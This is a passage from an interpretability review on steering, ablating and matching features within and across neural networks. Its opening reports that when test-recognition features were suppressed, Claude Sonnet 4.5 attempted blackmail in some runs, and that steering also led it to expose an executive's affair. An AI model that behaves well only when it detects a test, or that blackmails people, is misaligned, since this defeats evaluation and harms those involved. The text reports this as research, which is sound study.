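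Gurnee and colleagues tested the final version of Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail scenario after removing the lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The model's good behaviour therefore depended partly on recognising the test. It still refused in most of the altered runs, usually on ethical grounds.

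### Vectors that are too large

A large enough vector can push activations far outside their range on ordinary text, where the model's behaviour may reveal little about how it normally works. When steered strongly away from "calm", at −0.1, Claude often emailed the whole company about the affair instead of blackmailing the executive. Steering towards "angry" increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025. At higher strengths blackmail fell, but the model angrily exposed the affair instead, so the lower rate didn't mean that it behaved better.

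Researchers can guard against this by testing a range of strengths, reading the outputs, and comparing the strengths with those the feature reaches on ordinary text. By this standard, the preference results are weaker than the blackmail results, because the steering strength was 0.5, ten times that in the table, although it was applied only to the tokens that described an activity. But a vector's link with preferences, measured without steering, predicted its steering effect well, with a correlation of 0.85 across the 35 emotions tested. An exchange largely avoids the problem because it reuses strengths already present in the activations, but doubling the strength, as in some of the country swaps, loses part of that advantage.

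### Effects that random directions also produce

Even a moderate change can disturb a network in ways unrelated to the concept, so researchers usually use a random direction of the same length as a control. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens vectors at each token while the model described its stream of consciousness. Its descriptions became much more mechanical, while control changes of the same size had little effect.

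Two vectors of equal length may not disrupt the network equally. In the middle layers, MLPs amplified lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. Almost any direction the network uses might therefore have a larger effect than a random one, whatever concept it represents. One solution is to match the vectors by how much they disrupt the network instead of by length, as *All Quiet on the Neural Front* did for steering with a pain direction.

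Another is to compare two features that the network was using at the same moment. Liu and Deng switched off a latent they had labelled from the weights and measured the change in the score of the token it was supposed to promote most. They then did the same with a latent of matched size that was active at the same position but had no clear group of associated tokens. The labelled latent had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for labelled latents and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the others. These tests used the text on which each labelled latent was most active, so they show that its effect is specific, but not how much it matters in ordinary use.

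The best comparison for a claim about one emotion is another emotion. If "sad" had increased blackmail as much as "desperate" did, the label "desperate" would have been too narrow.

### Features that are readable but unused

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered "French". When asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. "Spanish" was about equally readable from the activations in all these tasks, but the swap affected only some of them.

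The same swap worked when the model had to name the language, so a faulty method can't explain why the swap failed on the continuation task. The model must have used another representation of Spanish to keep writing it. A claim that a model uses a feature therefore has to specify the task, which supports Harding's decision to tie representation to tasks. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, see a possible parallel in visual illusions, which change what people report seeing but do not always change how they move their hands.

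A feature can also seem to affect the answer directly when it really works through another feature. For another 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues made vectors for the unspoken concepts without the lens and again split off the lens part. Swapping the remainder still changed the answer in 28% of trials, but this fell to 6% when they held the concept's lens strengths at their original values. Most of the remainder's effect had come from later layers writing the new concept back into the lens directions.

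### From causal use to meaning

Unlike recordings, these experiments show that later layers use a feature that accompanies a concept. Harding and Yetman both require such use before calling a state a representation. Exchanging features can also narrow down what they represent. A feature that only made the word "Paris" more likely could explain the change of capital, but not the changes of language and continent. On an inferential role theory, that pattern of effects is part of what makes the feature mean France.

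The pattern can still fit more than one concept. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the "desperate" vector may partly track the situation of an agent running out of options. People often describe such situations in emotional language, so stories about desperation would yield much the same vector whether it tracked the emotion or the situation. In both cases, we would also expect the vector to be active after failed attempts at a task, and strengthening it to lead to cheating.

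Peiris points out that steering towards "desperate" increased cheating without making the model sound desperate. In Anthropic's tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors became more active as the model presented a wrong proof. Neither observation settles what the vectors represent, since desperate people can sound composed and people are often satisfied with wrong proofs they believe are right. Peiris proposes applying the emotion vectors to cases where the model concealed its rule-breaking. If the vectors stayed inactive while latents for concealment were strongly active, they would be missing something important, but this would not show what the "desperate" vector means.

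Joshi and colleagues argue that an experiment can only narrow the possible explanations down to a group that the available tests do not distinguish. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same until someone brings a magnet. For the "desperate" vector, a test that separates the explanations would need texts with the emotion but not the situation, and texts with the situation but not the emotion. A gambler who is frantic despite having several ways out is an example of the first, and a chess player who calmly sees that every move loses is an example of the second. Researchers could build a direction from each kind of text and test which one increases cheating.

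Even a clear result would not show whether the feature represents desperation or talk of desperation. The inputs and outputs in these experiments are text, so a model that has learned how people write about desperate characters could respond to every intervention just as a model that represents desperation itself would.

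## Theorems and measurements of overall similarity between networks

Researchers use recordings and interventions to study one network at a time, which does not establish whether a second network has the same features. Mathematicians have found conditions under which two networks must have the same features. Real networks meet those conditions only partly, so researchers have also measured how similar trained networks are.

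### Networks with identical predictions

A language model chooses its next token by taking the dot product of its final activation $h(x)$ for a text $x$ with a vector $u_y$ for each possible token $y$. The larger the dot product, the more probable the token. If $y_0$ is some reference token, then

$$\ln\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)} = h(x)\cdot(u_y - u_{y_0})$$

Suppose two networks give every token the same probability after every text. The left side is then the same for both, so the right sides must be equal too, even if their activations and token vectors differ.

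Suppose networks A and B have two numbers per activation and assign the same probabilities to the next token, with "the" as the reference token. After some text, "ache" is about 20 times as probable as "the" (a log ratio of 3) and "joy" about 2.7 times as probable (a log ratio of 1). If the vector differences for "ache" and "joy" are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in A, its activation has to be (3, 1). If they are (1, 1) and (0, 1) in B, its activation has to be (2, 1). For every text, subtracting A's second number from its first and keeping the second gives B's activation.

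*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) contains an early proof that a fixed linear map of this kind exists for a broad family of models. Its main assumption, called diversity, is that the activations and the token vectors each vary in as many independent directions as the activation has dimensions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, point out that GPT-2 easily has enough token vectors, with about 50,000 tokens and only thousands of dimensions. The theorem also assumes that both networks' final activations have the same number of dimensions, but the earlier layers can differ.

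A linear map turns directions into directions, so a probe for pain in one network would have an exact counterpart in the other. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) studied patterns such as the step from "easy" to "easiest" being parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". They dropped the diversity assumption and proved that, under suitable conditions, such a pattern holds either in all networks with the same predictions or in none of them. A linear map can also change distances by stretching one direction and squeezing another, so even two networks with identical predictions could fail the comparison of distances that Laakso and Cottrell used.

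Separately trained networks never have exactly the same predictions, and Nielsen and colleagues proved that nearly identical predictions do not guarantee that a linear map relates the networks' representations. Suppose a network sorts photographs into ten classes, and the activations for each class form a cluster that points towards the vector for its label. One can build a second network in which the clusters and their label vectors have swapped places, so that cats are next to lorries instead of dogs. If the label vectors are long enough, both networks put almost all their probability on the right label for every photograph. Their predictions are then as close as one likes, but no linear map converts one arrangement into the other. Nielsen and colleagues also found quite dissimilar representations in networks that were not deliberately built to differ and that did about equally well on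 CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes.

Two networks can be close in Kullback–Leibler divergence and still have dissimilar representations, because the divergence averages log ratios of probabilities and gives little weight to improbable outcomes. If one network gives a token a probability of one in a million and the other one in a billion, the log-probabilities differ by 6.9. That can reflect a large difference in activations, but the token adds only about seven millionths to the divergence. Nielsen and colleagues defined another distance, based on how log-probabilities vary, and proved that networks close by this measure have similar representations. In their synthetic experiments, wider networks were closer by this measure and had more similar representations.

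Language models are probably less exposed to this problem than image classifiers. A photograph in CIFAR-10 has one right label, while most texts have many reasonable continuations, so a language model has to get the relative probabilities of many tokens right. Nobody has shown that this requirement is enough to avoid the problem.

### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Even a perfect linear map between two networks doesn't determine which directions are the features. A sparse autoencoder can produce a candidate dictionary of features, but many other dictionaries might do equally well.

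Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) proved in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that, under certain conditions, the smallest dictionary of features that rebuilds a network's activations at a given sparsity is unique. They assume that some dictionary of $M$ directions rebuilds every activation exactly, using at most $K$ of them at a time. They also assume that different sparse combinations stay distinguishable after the network packs them together, and that every set of $K$ features occurs together in some inputs, with sufficiently varied strengths. Any other well-behaved dictionary that rebuilds the activations with at most $K$ active entries must then have more than $M$ entries, unless it is the same dictionary in a different order. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ entries needs at least twice as many active entries on some input.

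For example, suppose someone sees a tree beside a pavement every day and coins one word for the pair. To mention the tree on its own, they would need a second word meaning "without the pavement". Separate words for the tree and the pavement would have been better.

The condition on combinations is the doubtful one. It fails in the earlier migraine example, where whatever is special about migraines never occurs without pain. Another theorem by Peng and colleagues covers features that occur only with a broader feature. It implies that an SAE may lose the broader feature as it grows but should find it again once it is large enough. They also predicted that SAEs of different sizes, trained on one network, would share many features. As predicted, about 70% of the features in their SAEs with roughly 4,000 entries had matches in all the larger ones.

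The uniqueness theorem concerns one network, but it becomes more interesting in combination with the theorem about identical predictions. If the activations of network B are $Dz$, where $D$ is a dictionary and $z$ lists the strengths of the features, and a linear map $T$ converts them into the activations of network A, then

$$h_A = T h_B = (TD)\,z$$

Network A therefore has the same features, active on the same inputs, but along different directions. If $TD$ is also well-behaved, it is A's only efficient dictionary, apart from order and scale. This result is about as close as current theory gets to proving that features are universal, but it assumes identical predictions, exact sparsity and many different combinations of features.

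### Natural latents

The theorems discussed so far compare networks with the same kind of output layer. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when two minds of any design can translate each other's concepts. They imagine two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different unobserved quantities. Statisticians call such quantities latent variables. They are unrelated to the latents of a sparse autoencoder.

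Take 1,000 throws of a loaded die, with the first 500 as $X_1$ and the last 500 as $X_2$. Alice explains the throws by the die's bias, which has two useful properties:

- **Mediation:** once you know the bias, the first 500 throws tell you nothing more about the last 500.
- **Redundancy:** you can work out the bias, nearly enough, from either half alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call a quantity with both properties a natural latent. Temperature is another example, because any sizeable chunk of a gas in equilibrium is enough to determine the temperature, and distant chunks have almost nothing else in common.

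They proved that if Alice uses a natural latent, any explanation Bob chooses determines its value, provided that his explanation also satisfies mediation. Bob's explanation must contain everything the two halves have in common, which includes Alice's quantity because it can be read off either half. Conversely, Alice can be sure of a translation only if her quantity can be read off each half, because Bob is allowed to use the first 500 throws, or the last 500, as his explanation.

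The theorem still applies when its conditions hold only approximately, which matters because few things satisfy them exactly. In one example, Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Knowing the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

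Only half of the theorem's result applies to pain. Suppose two doctors write separate notes about one patient, and either note is enough to tell whether the patient is in pain. Being in pain is then redundant, but it does not mediate, because the notes also share the patient's age and diagnosis. Redundancy alone still implies that anything that explains all the agreement between the notes must determine whether the patient is in pain. But Bob could store that fact mixed up with the age and diagnosis, in a form that is hard to extract, and have no separate feature for pain. The theorem's assumption of shared predictions is also hard to meet. A person and a text-trained network might agree about the notes, but only the person makes predictions about what the patient will feel.

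### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

By 2024, researchers had plenty of scattered evidence that trained networks resemble each other. In one type of experiment, they joined the early layers of one image network to the late layers of another with a simple learned map, and the combined network still worked well. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposed a general explanation, that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of objects outside.

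Their argument starts from the fact that a photograph and its caption both come from the same scene in the world. A network that models photographs well has to capture something about scenes, and so does a network that models captions well. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room for networks to differ. If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to reach it.

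To test this, Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks resembled each other more than the weak ones did. They then gave captions from Wikipedia to language models and the matching pictures to image networks. Better language models resembled the image networks more closely, even though they had learned from text alone. Huh and colleagues acknowledged as a limit that different senses pick up different information. Touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

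### Measuring similarity and correcting for chance

Their main measure was neighbour overlap. For each input, they found the $k$ inputs with the most similar activations in each network and calculated the fraction that appeared on both lists. If the three nearest neighbours of "burn" are "ache", "scald" and "itch" in one network and "ache", "scald" and "flame" in the other, the overlap is 2/3. The score is the average overlap across all inputs.

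The other common measure is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Subtract the average activation in each network, then take the dot product for every pair of inputs. This gives one table of similarities for each network, $K$ and $L$, and CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

This similarity score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating all the activations or scaling them all by the same factor doesn't change it, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains.

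Unequal stretching can change both CKA and nearest neighbours. Suppose a network has the activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) for four inputs, and a second network has the same activations with the second number tripled. CKA falls from 1 to 0.78, and the nearest neighbour of (1, 0) becomes (−1, 0), which used to be the furthest away. The second network's later weights could undo the stretching, so the two networks might still make identical predictions. The theorem about identical predictions therefore doesn't guarantee high similarity on either measure.

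Whether trained networks differ in this way depends partly on the training method. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, trained pairs of simple linear networks to compress and rebuild their input. With ordinary gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs at any sample size had closely matching neighbours or high CKA. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pairs agreed reliably from about 4,000 examples upwards. In realistic image networks, neighbours matched in all 96 pairs trained on 250,000 images, even without weight decay.

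A similarity score also needs a baseline, since unrelated networks rarely score zero. For neighbour overlap the baseline is easy to calculate. With 1,001 inputs and 10 neighbours, each of the 10 neighbours in the first network has a 10 in 1,000 chance of being on the second network's list. In general,

$$\text{chance overlap} = \frac{k}{n-1} = \frac{10}{1000} = 1\%$$

This assumes that the two networks are unrelated and that no two distances are tied. It doesn't depend on the size of the networks.

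*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that the chance level of CKA, the score expected for two unrelated networks, grows with the width of the activations relative to the number of inputs. Shi and colleagues give an exact formula that uses effective dimension instead of width. Effective dimension is roughly the number of directions in which the activations vary much. With 1,001 inputs, the chance level is 100/1,000, or 0.1, if both networks have an effective dimension of 100, and 0.5 if both have an effective dimension of 500.

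Gröger and colleagues found a second source of inflation in similarity scores. Researchers usually don't know which layers to compare, so they compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 chances for a high score by luck, and two with 40 layers each give 1,600. Larger models are both wider and deeper, so their scores would rise with size even if they were not becoming more alike.

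Their correction is to shuffle the inputs of one network, so that each picture goes with a random caption, and recompute the best score over all layers. Many shuffles show what chance can produce. If 95% of the shuffled scores fall below a threshold $\tau$, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau}$$

or zero if $s$ is below $\tau$. A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17.

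Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of image and language models, using the 1,024 pictures and captions from the original study. Before calibration, CKA scores correlated at 0.86 with the language models' ability. After calibration, the correlation fell to 0.45, and the scores did not rise systematically with model size. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. As the language models' ability increased, the paired models shared more neighbours, but the distances between those neighbours did not become more similar. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker hypothesis, named after Plato's student Aristotle, that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods.

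### The dispute over what converges

Among 1,024 inputs, though, an input's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the 10 nearest neighbours but searched for them in much larger collections. For one image network and one language model, the overlap fell from 13.5% among 1,024 inputs to 0.8% among 15 million. Pairs of networks of the same kind, such as two language models, still had overlaps of 35% to 62% in the large collections. When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of each collection as neighbours, the overlap between images and text stayed stable.

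The likely explanation is that the two kinds of network represent broad categories similarly but differ in the details. For a picture of a car, the image network's closest match is a car in the same pose, while the language model's closest match is a caption about the same make of car. Both matches are reasonable. If concept features follow this pattern, networks might all represent pain as closer to itching than to arithmetic but differ on whether a burn is more like a sting or a bruise.

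Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including recent ones. Among the newer models, those that did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer resembled the image network more closely, contrary to the trend that Huh and colleagues had reported. The trend partly continued on the benchmarks of general language prediction used in the original study.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected to the local hypothesis because comparing neighbour overlap with CKA changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore used a global measure that ignores exact distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. Two models agree to the extent that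 their trees contain the same links. After calibration, this agreement still grew with the models' ability. When the lengths of the shared links also had to match, agreement weakened for both trees and neighbours. The paper concluded that models converge on which things are related, locally and globally, and much less on distances.

Shi and colleagues replied in October 2026 that these studies apply tests of different strength. For example, if one network's distances are the squares of another's, every list of neighbours and every spanning tree is the same in both, but CKA can be much lower. Two networks can therefore pass a weaker test and fail a stronger one without contradiction. They also found that the spanning tree is less global than it looks. It always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of those that the image and language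 models shared.

They argue that overlap falls on larger test sets at least partly because the scale changes, since the nearest 10 items among millions are much closer than the nearest 10 among a thousand. The scale does change, but this is a weaker reply than it seems, because identical representations would agree at every scale. In their own tests, overlap hardly changed with the size of the collection for language models that differed only in their random starting point, but it fell steeply for image–language pairs. Koepke and colleagues found the same.

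Shi and colleagues have a better case about global convergence. Calibration compares the best score over all layers with the largest score that chance produces in any layer, even if the best match was in a layer where chance scores are low. Suppose a small model scores 0.5 with a threshold of 0.2, and a large one scores 0.6 with a threshold of 0.45. Their calibrated scores are 0.38 and 0.27, so the large model now seems less similar than the small one. The table uses rank correlation to show how strongly CKA rose with model size in four families of language models.

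| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend persisted in Pythia, where the raw scores grew faster than the thresholds. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed middle or final layers, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

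The evidence does not settle the question either way. On LLaMA-1, calibrating each pair of layers before choosing the best also reversed the trend, which Shi and colleagues had not expected. A small change in how they prepared the activations reversed the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. Two of the families have only three sizes each. Real image and language models also order distances differently, rather than just putting the same order on different scales. After the best linear adjustment, allowing any other order-preserving change explained at most about 0.1% of the remaining difference.

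### What overall similarity implies for single features

Networks may resemble each other partly because they share features. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) proposes that every input has a small set of attributes, and that each network represents the input as a weighted sum of directions for those attributes, using its own directions and weights. Inputs that share many attributes would then be neighbours in any network that has learned those attributes well, but the exact distances between them could differ because the weights can differ. This would explain why networks agree on neighbours but not on distances.

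Sparse autoencoders trained on a range of models produced features that were usually more alike across models than the activations they came from. Alignment between language models and text-embedding models was also higher for common words than for rare ones, as expected if networks learn an attribute more accurately from more examples. Alignment is therefore probably higher for "pain", a common word, than for specialised concepts.

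But a high similarity score can't establish that two networks share any particular feature. Suppose a network has 100 perpendicular, independent and equally strong features, and a second network has all of them except the one for pain. Their CKA is 0.995. If the second network instead has all 100 features, but one is ten times as strong as in the first, their CKA is about 0.20, even though no feature is missing.

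Real activations are much stronger in some directions than in others, which makes the problem worse for rare concepts. In a comparison of image and language models by Koepke and colleagues, three directions carried 80% of the weight in CKA. A feature that is active on one text in a thousand would hardly affect such a score, whether or not the networks shared it. Neighbour overlap has a similar weakness. A sentence about a migraine may have the same neighbours in two networks only because both group medical texts together.

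Calibration doesn't help with this, because shuffling only rules out agreement by chance. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without an independent account of what determines a representation's content, supporters of the Platonic hypothesis risk mistaking spurious correlation for a shared representation of reality.

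## Matching individual features across separately trained networks

To test whether two networks share a pain feature, researchers have to pick out a candidate in each and compare them. Each SAE supplies thousands of candidates, but two SAEs trained on the same network learn partly different sets of features, even if they differ only in the random seed that sets their initial weights.

### What changes with the seed

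In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same data from Llama 3 8B with different random seeds. The SAEs shared only about 30% of their latents, according to *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari et al., 2026). If every latent corresponded to something in the network, changing the seed should hardly change which latents an SAE learns.

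Later work suggests that the other 70% are not just noise. In 2026, Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues estimated how often each latent reappears across many SAEs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction and lie together in small subspaces that do reappear. For example, one SAE might cover a three-dimensional subspace with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another with (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets span the same subspace, but no direction in one has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so none match at the usual threshold of 0.7. If the latents in the first SAE stood for burns, stings and bruises, each latent in the second would be a different blend of all three.

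Lim and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with three seeds on Pythia-70m, a very small language model. TopK SAEs have no penalty on activity and keep only the *k* strongest latents at each token. A latent counted as stable if each of the other two dictionaries had a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. About 64% of latents were stable at *k* = 64, 56% at *k* = 128, and 3% at *k* = 256. At *k* = 256 most latents were never active, but even among the rest only 16% were stable. Each Pythia-70m activation has just 512 numbers, so a reconstruction from 256 directions is hardly sparse, and the uniqueness theorem gives no reason to expect agreement.

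The 64% isn't directly comparable with the 30% for Llama. Lim and colleagues compared only the directions that latents add to the reconstruction, and let several latents match the same partner. Paulo and Belrose matched latents one to one, and also compared the encoder directions, which determine when each latent is active.

Lim and colleagues also examined which latents reappear across seeds. They measured how crowded each latent was by its average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded latents were more stable, and crowding alone predicted stability with an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.61 for how often a latent was active. The researchers had expected isolated latents to be more stable, because every seed should have to find a direction that has no others near it.

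Stable latents and their best matches were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the next-best match was close to zero. This suggests that latents in crowded regions were not passing the threshold just by matching neighbours of their true counterparts. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions may hold important concepts that every training run has to represent. If so, a latent for pain, surrounded by latents for aches, burns and stings, might be more reproducible than most.

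### More data and different data

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether SAEs match more closely when trained on more data. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. A latent counted as recovered if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same latent in the other SAE, with cosine similarities above 0.7. The table shows results for BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, and for SAEs with an activity penalty.

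| Training tokens | Recovered, BatchTopK | Recovered, activity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

More data helps. Lim and colleagues also found that stability rose with training, except with 256 active latents, where it stayed near zero. Reconstruction quality came close to the reference much earlier in training, so an SAE can reconstruct a network's activations well with latents that a longer run would replace. In one pair of latents with a middling cosine similarity, the small SAE's latent responded to medical words, while its partner in the reference responded to mathematical expressions and code.

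The percentages may even overstate how well the method works. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe have the same index number in both dictionaries. With thousands of latents, this is very unlikely to happen by chance, which suggests that both SAEs started from the same random weights. That would make their features more likely to match than those of SAEs trained from different seeds.

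Peng and colleagues provide some contrary evidence. They trained SAEs on different collections of text, all encoded by the same embedding model. Between 26% and 59% of the SAE directions matched, depending on the pair of collections, compared with at most 15% of principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. SAE latents therefore depend much less on the choice of text than principal components do. The latents that were common in both collections were the most likely to match.

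These comparisons are all within one network. In comparisons between networks, the seed, like dictionary size, could therefore explain why one SAE lacks a latent that another has.

### Pairing latents after training

The simplest way to compare two networks is to train an SAE on each separately and then look for matching features. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) did this in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They ran the same text through both models, using between 10,000 and 30,000 tokens in the main comparisons, and recorded the activity of every latent at every token. They then paired each latent in one SAE with the latent in the other whose activity correlated most strongly with its own.

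This method gives every latent a partner, even when the match is poor, so Lan and colleagues filtered the pairs. They dropped pairs whose strongest tokens were punctuation, spaces or end-of-text markers, and pairs whose five strongest tokens had no keyword in common. They also dropped cases where several latents had the same partner. This filtering typically left about 20% of the pairs.

Next, they asked whether the paired latents had similar positions in their two spaces. One measure, SVCCA, removes minor variation from the two sets of directions, then finds the linear transformations that make them correlate best. Another correlates the distances between latents in one space with the distances between their partners in the other, much as Laakso and Cottrell did for colour samples. The table gives scores for one middle layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

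| Measure | Pairs matched by activity | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear transformation (SVCCA) | 0.70 | 0.009 |
| Correlation of distances | 0.195 | 0.0004 |

Both scores are far above chance, but the distances agree only weakly. We would expect this if a linear map relates the two spaces but stretches some directions more than others. The weak agreement is a problem for Churchland's account, which requires the distances to match.

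Lan and colleagues also measured similarity separately for groups of latents. Between Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, 24 latents for emotions scored 0.83 on SVCCA, compared with 0.15 when the pairs were shuffled. Between two Gemma models, latents for emotions scored 0.60, but those for countries scored only 0.39, which was not significantly better than shuffled pairs. Small groups like these score higher by chance.

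These scores describe only the best-matching fifth of the pairs, after a filter that required shared keywords, so they don't measure how much of the two dictionaries is shared. Latents can also be active on the same tokens without being arranged alike. In some layers, pairs with an average correlation of about 0.6 had an SVCCA score of only 0.03. Correlating activity token by token also requires both models to split the text into the same tokens, so Lan and colleagues compared only models with the same tokenizer, mostly from one family.

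As a control, SAEs trained on a Pythia-70m with random weights showed very little similarity to SAEs from the trained model. This suggests that the matches depend on what networks learn and not just on the text. The control is weaker than it seems, because its SAEs had little training data and few pairs passed the filter even when both models were trained.

### Training one dictionary for several networks

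Researchers can avoid matching features by training a single dictionary on several networks at once. Universal SAEs, which Harrish Thasarathan and colleagues introduced in 2025, take this approach with vision models. Each model has its own encoder, which turns its activations into latent strengths, and its own decoder, which does the reverse. At each training step, one randomly chosen model encodes a batch of pictures, and every model's decoder has to rebuild that model's activations from this one encoding. If the chosen encoder activates latent 12 for dogs, latent 12 has to help every decoder rebuild its model's activations for pictures of dogs.

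In September 2026, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues presented a related method for language models in *SharedSAE*. They used small versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, which come from four developers and have different tokenizers. To align the models, they cut each text at points where all four tokenizers had reached the end of a token. Their dictionary has 32,768 latents, of which 128 are active at a time.

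The models choose the active latents together. If $a_m$ is the list of latent strengths from model $m$, the selection is

$$I = \mathrm{TopK}_{128}\left(\sum_{m} \frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m \rVert}\right)$$

Dividing each model's list of latent strengths by its Euclidean length keeps the model with the largest numbers from dominating the choice of active latents. Suppose there are two models and three latents, and only one latent can be active. Model A gives the strengths (3, 4, 0) and model B gives (60, 0, 80). Adding them gives (63, 4, 80), so the third latent is chosen even though it is inactive in A. Dividing by the lengths, 5 and 100, gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8). These add up to (1.2, 0.8, 0.8), so the first latent is chosen because it is fairly strong in both models. Each model then keeps its own original strengths for the chosen latents.

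Half of the time during training, only one randomly chosen model determines which latents are used, so that researchers can later use the dictionary with a single model. Each decoder must also rebuild its model's activations from the other models' latent strengths, which is called cross-reconstruction.

When each model selected latents independently, the shared dictionary explained an average of 80.3% of the variance in the activations, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs of the same size. Ognev and colleagues also measured how well each latent's strengths correlated between models. The median correlation was 0.785, compared with 0.428 when SAEs were trained separately and paired afterwards. At a typical position, 59 of the 128 latents each model chose were common to all four models, compared with about 3 expected by chance.

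The evidence for sharing is that the latents agree across models, and that making them agree lowered accuracy only slightly. The 96.6% alone does not show sharing, because four unrelated SAEs placed side by side would score 100%. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, so latent 12 could stand for dogs in Qwen and Tuesdays in Llama without any loss of accuracy.

### Whether training imposes the sharing

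Latents may agree across models only because training made them agree. In SPARC, an earlier method that also selects latents jointly across models, the agreement depended largely on joint selection. With it, SPARC's median correlation on the same four language models was 0.937, higher than SharedSAE's 0.901. When latents were selected separately for each model, SPARC's median fell to zero. A core of about 7,600 latents still matched across the models, but joint selection had hidden the mismatch among the rest.

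SharedSAE's median of 0.785 comes from runs in which each model's latents were selected separately, so joint selection during the test can't explain it. But each encoder had already been trained to select latents that suited the other models, so Ognev and colleagues varied both the training and the test.

In an earlier, smaller setup, they removed cross-reconstruction. The median correlation fell from 0.874 to 0.698, and the number of shared inputs among each latent's 50 strongest fell from 20 to 10. So cross-reconstruction produces some of the agreement, but not most of the correlation. However, this version still selected latents jointly during training, so it doesn't show what would happen without any pressure to agree.

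On Wikipedia text not used to train the dictionary, the median correlation was 0.72. Ognev and colleagues conclude that sharing is a property of the models and not of the training text. The result shows that the encoders had not merely memorised which latents go with which passages, but they could still have learned a common code in training that also works on new text.

A better test is to freeze the dictionary and attach a new model by training only that model's encoder and decoder. Ognev and colleagues did this with each of the four models in turn, holding it out when they trained the dictionary. The attached model had a median correlation of 0.785 with the others, and the dictionary explained about 98% as much of its variance as a separate SAE did. The method also worked for Qwen3.5-2B, which replaces most of the usual attention with a different mechanism. The new model could not have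 influenced what the latents stand for, so its activations must already contain the information needed to compute them. However, its encoder learned to imitate the other models' selections.

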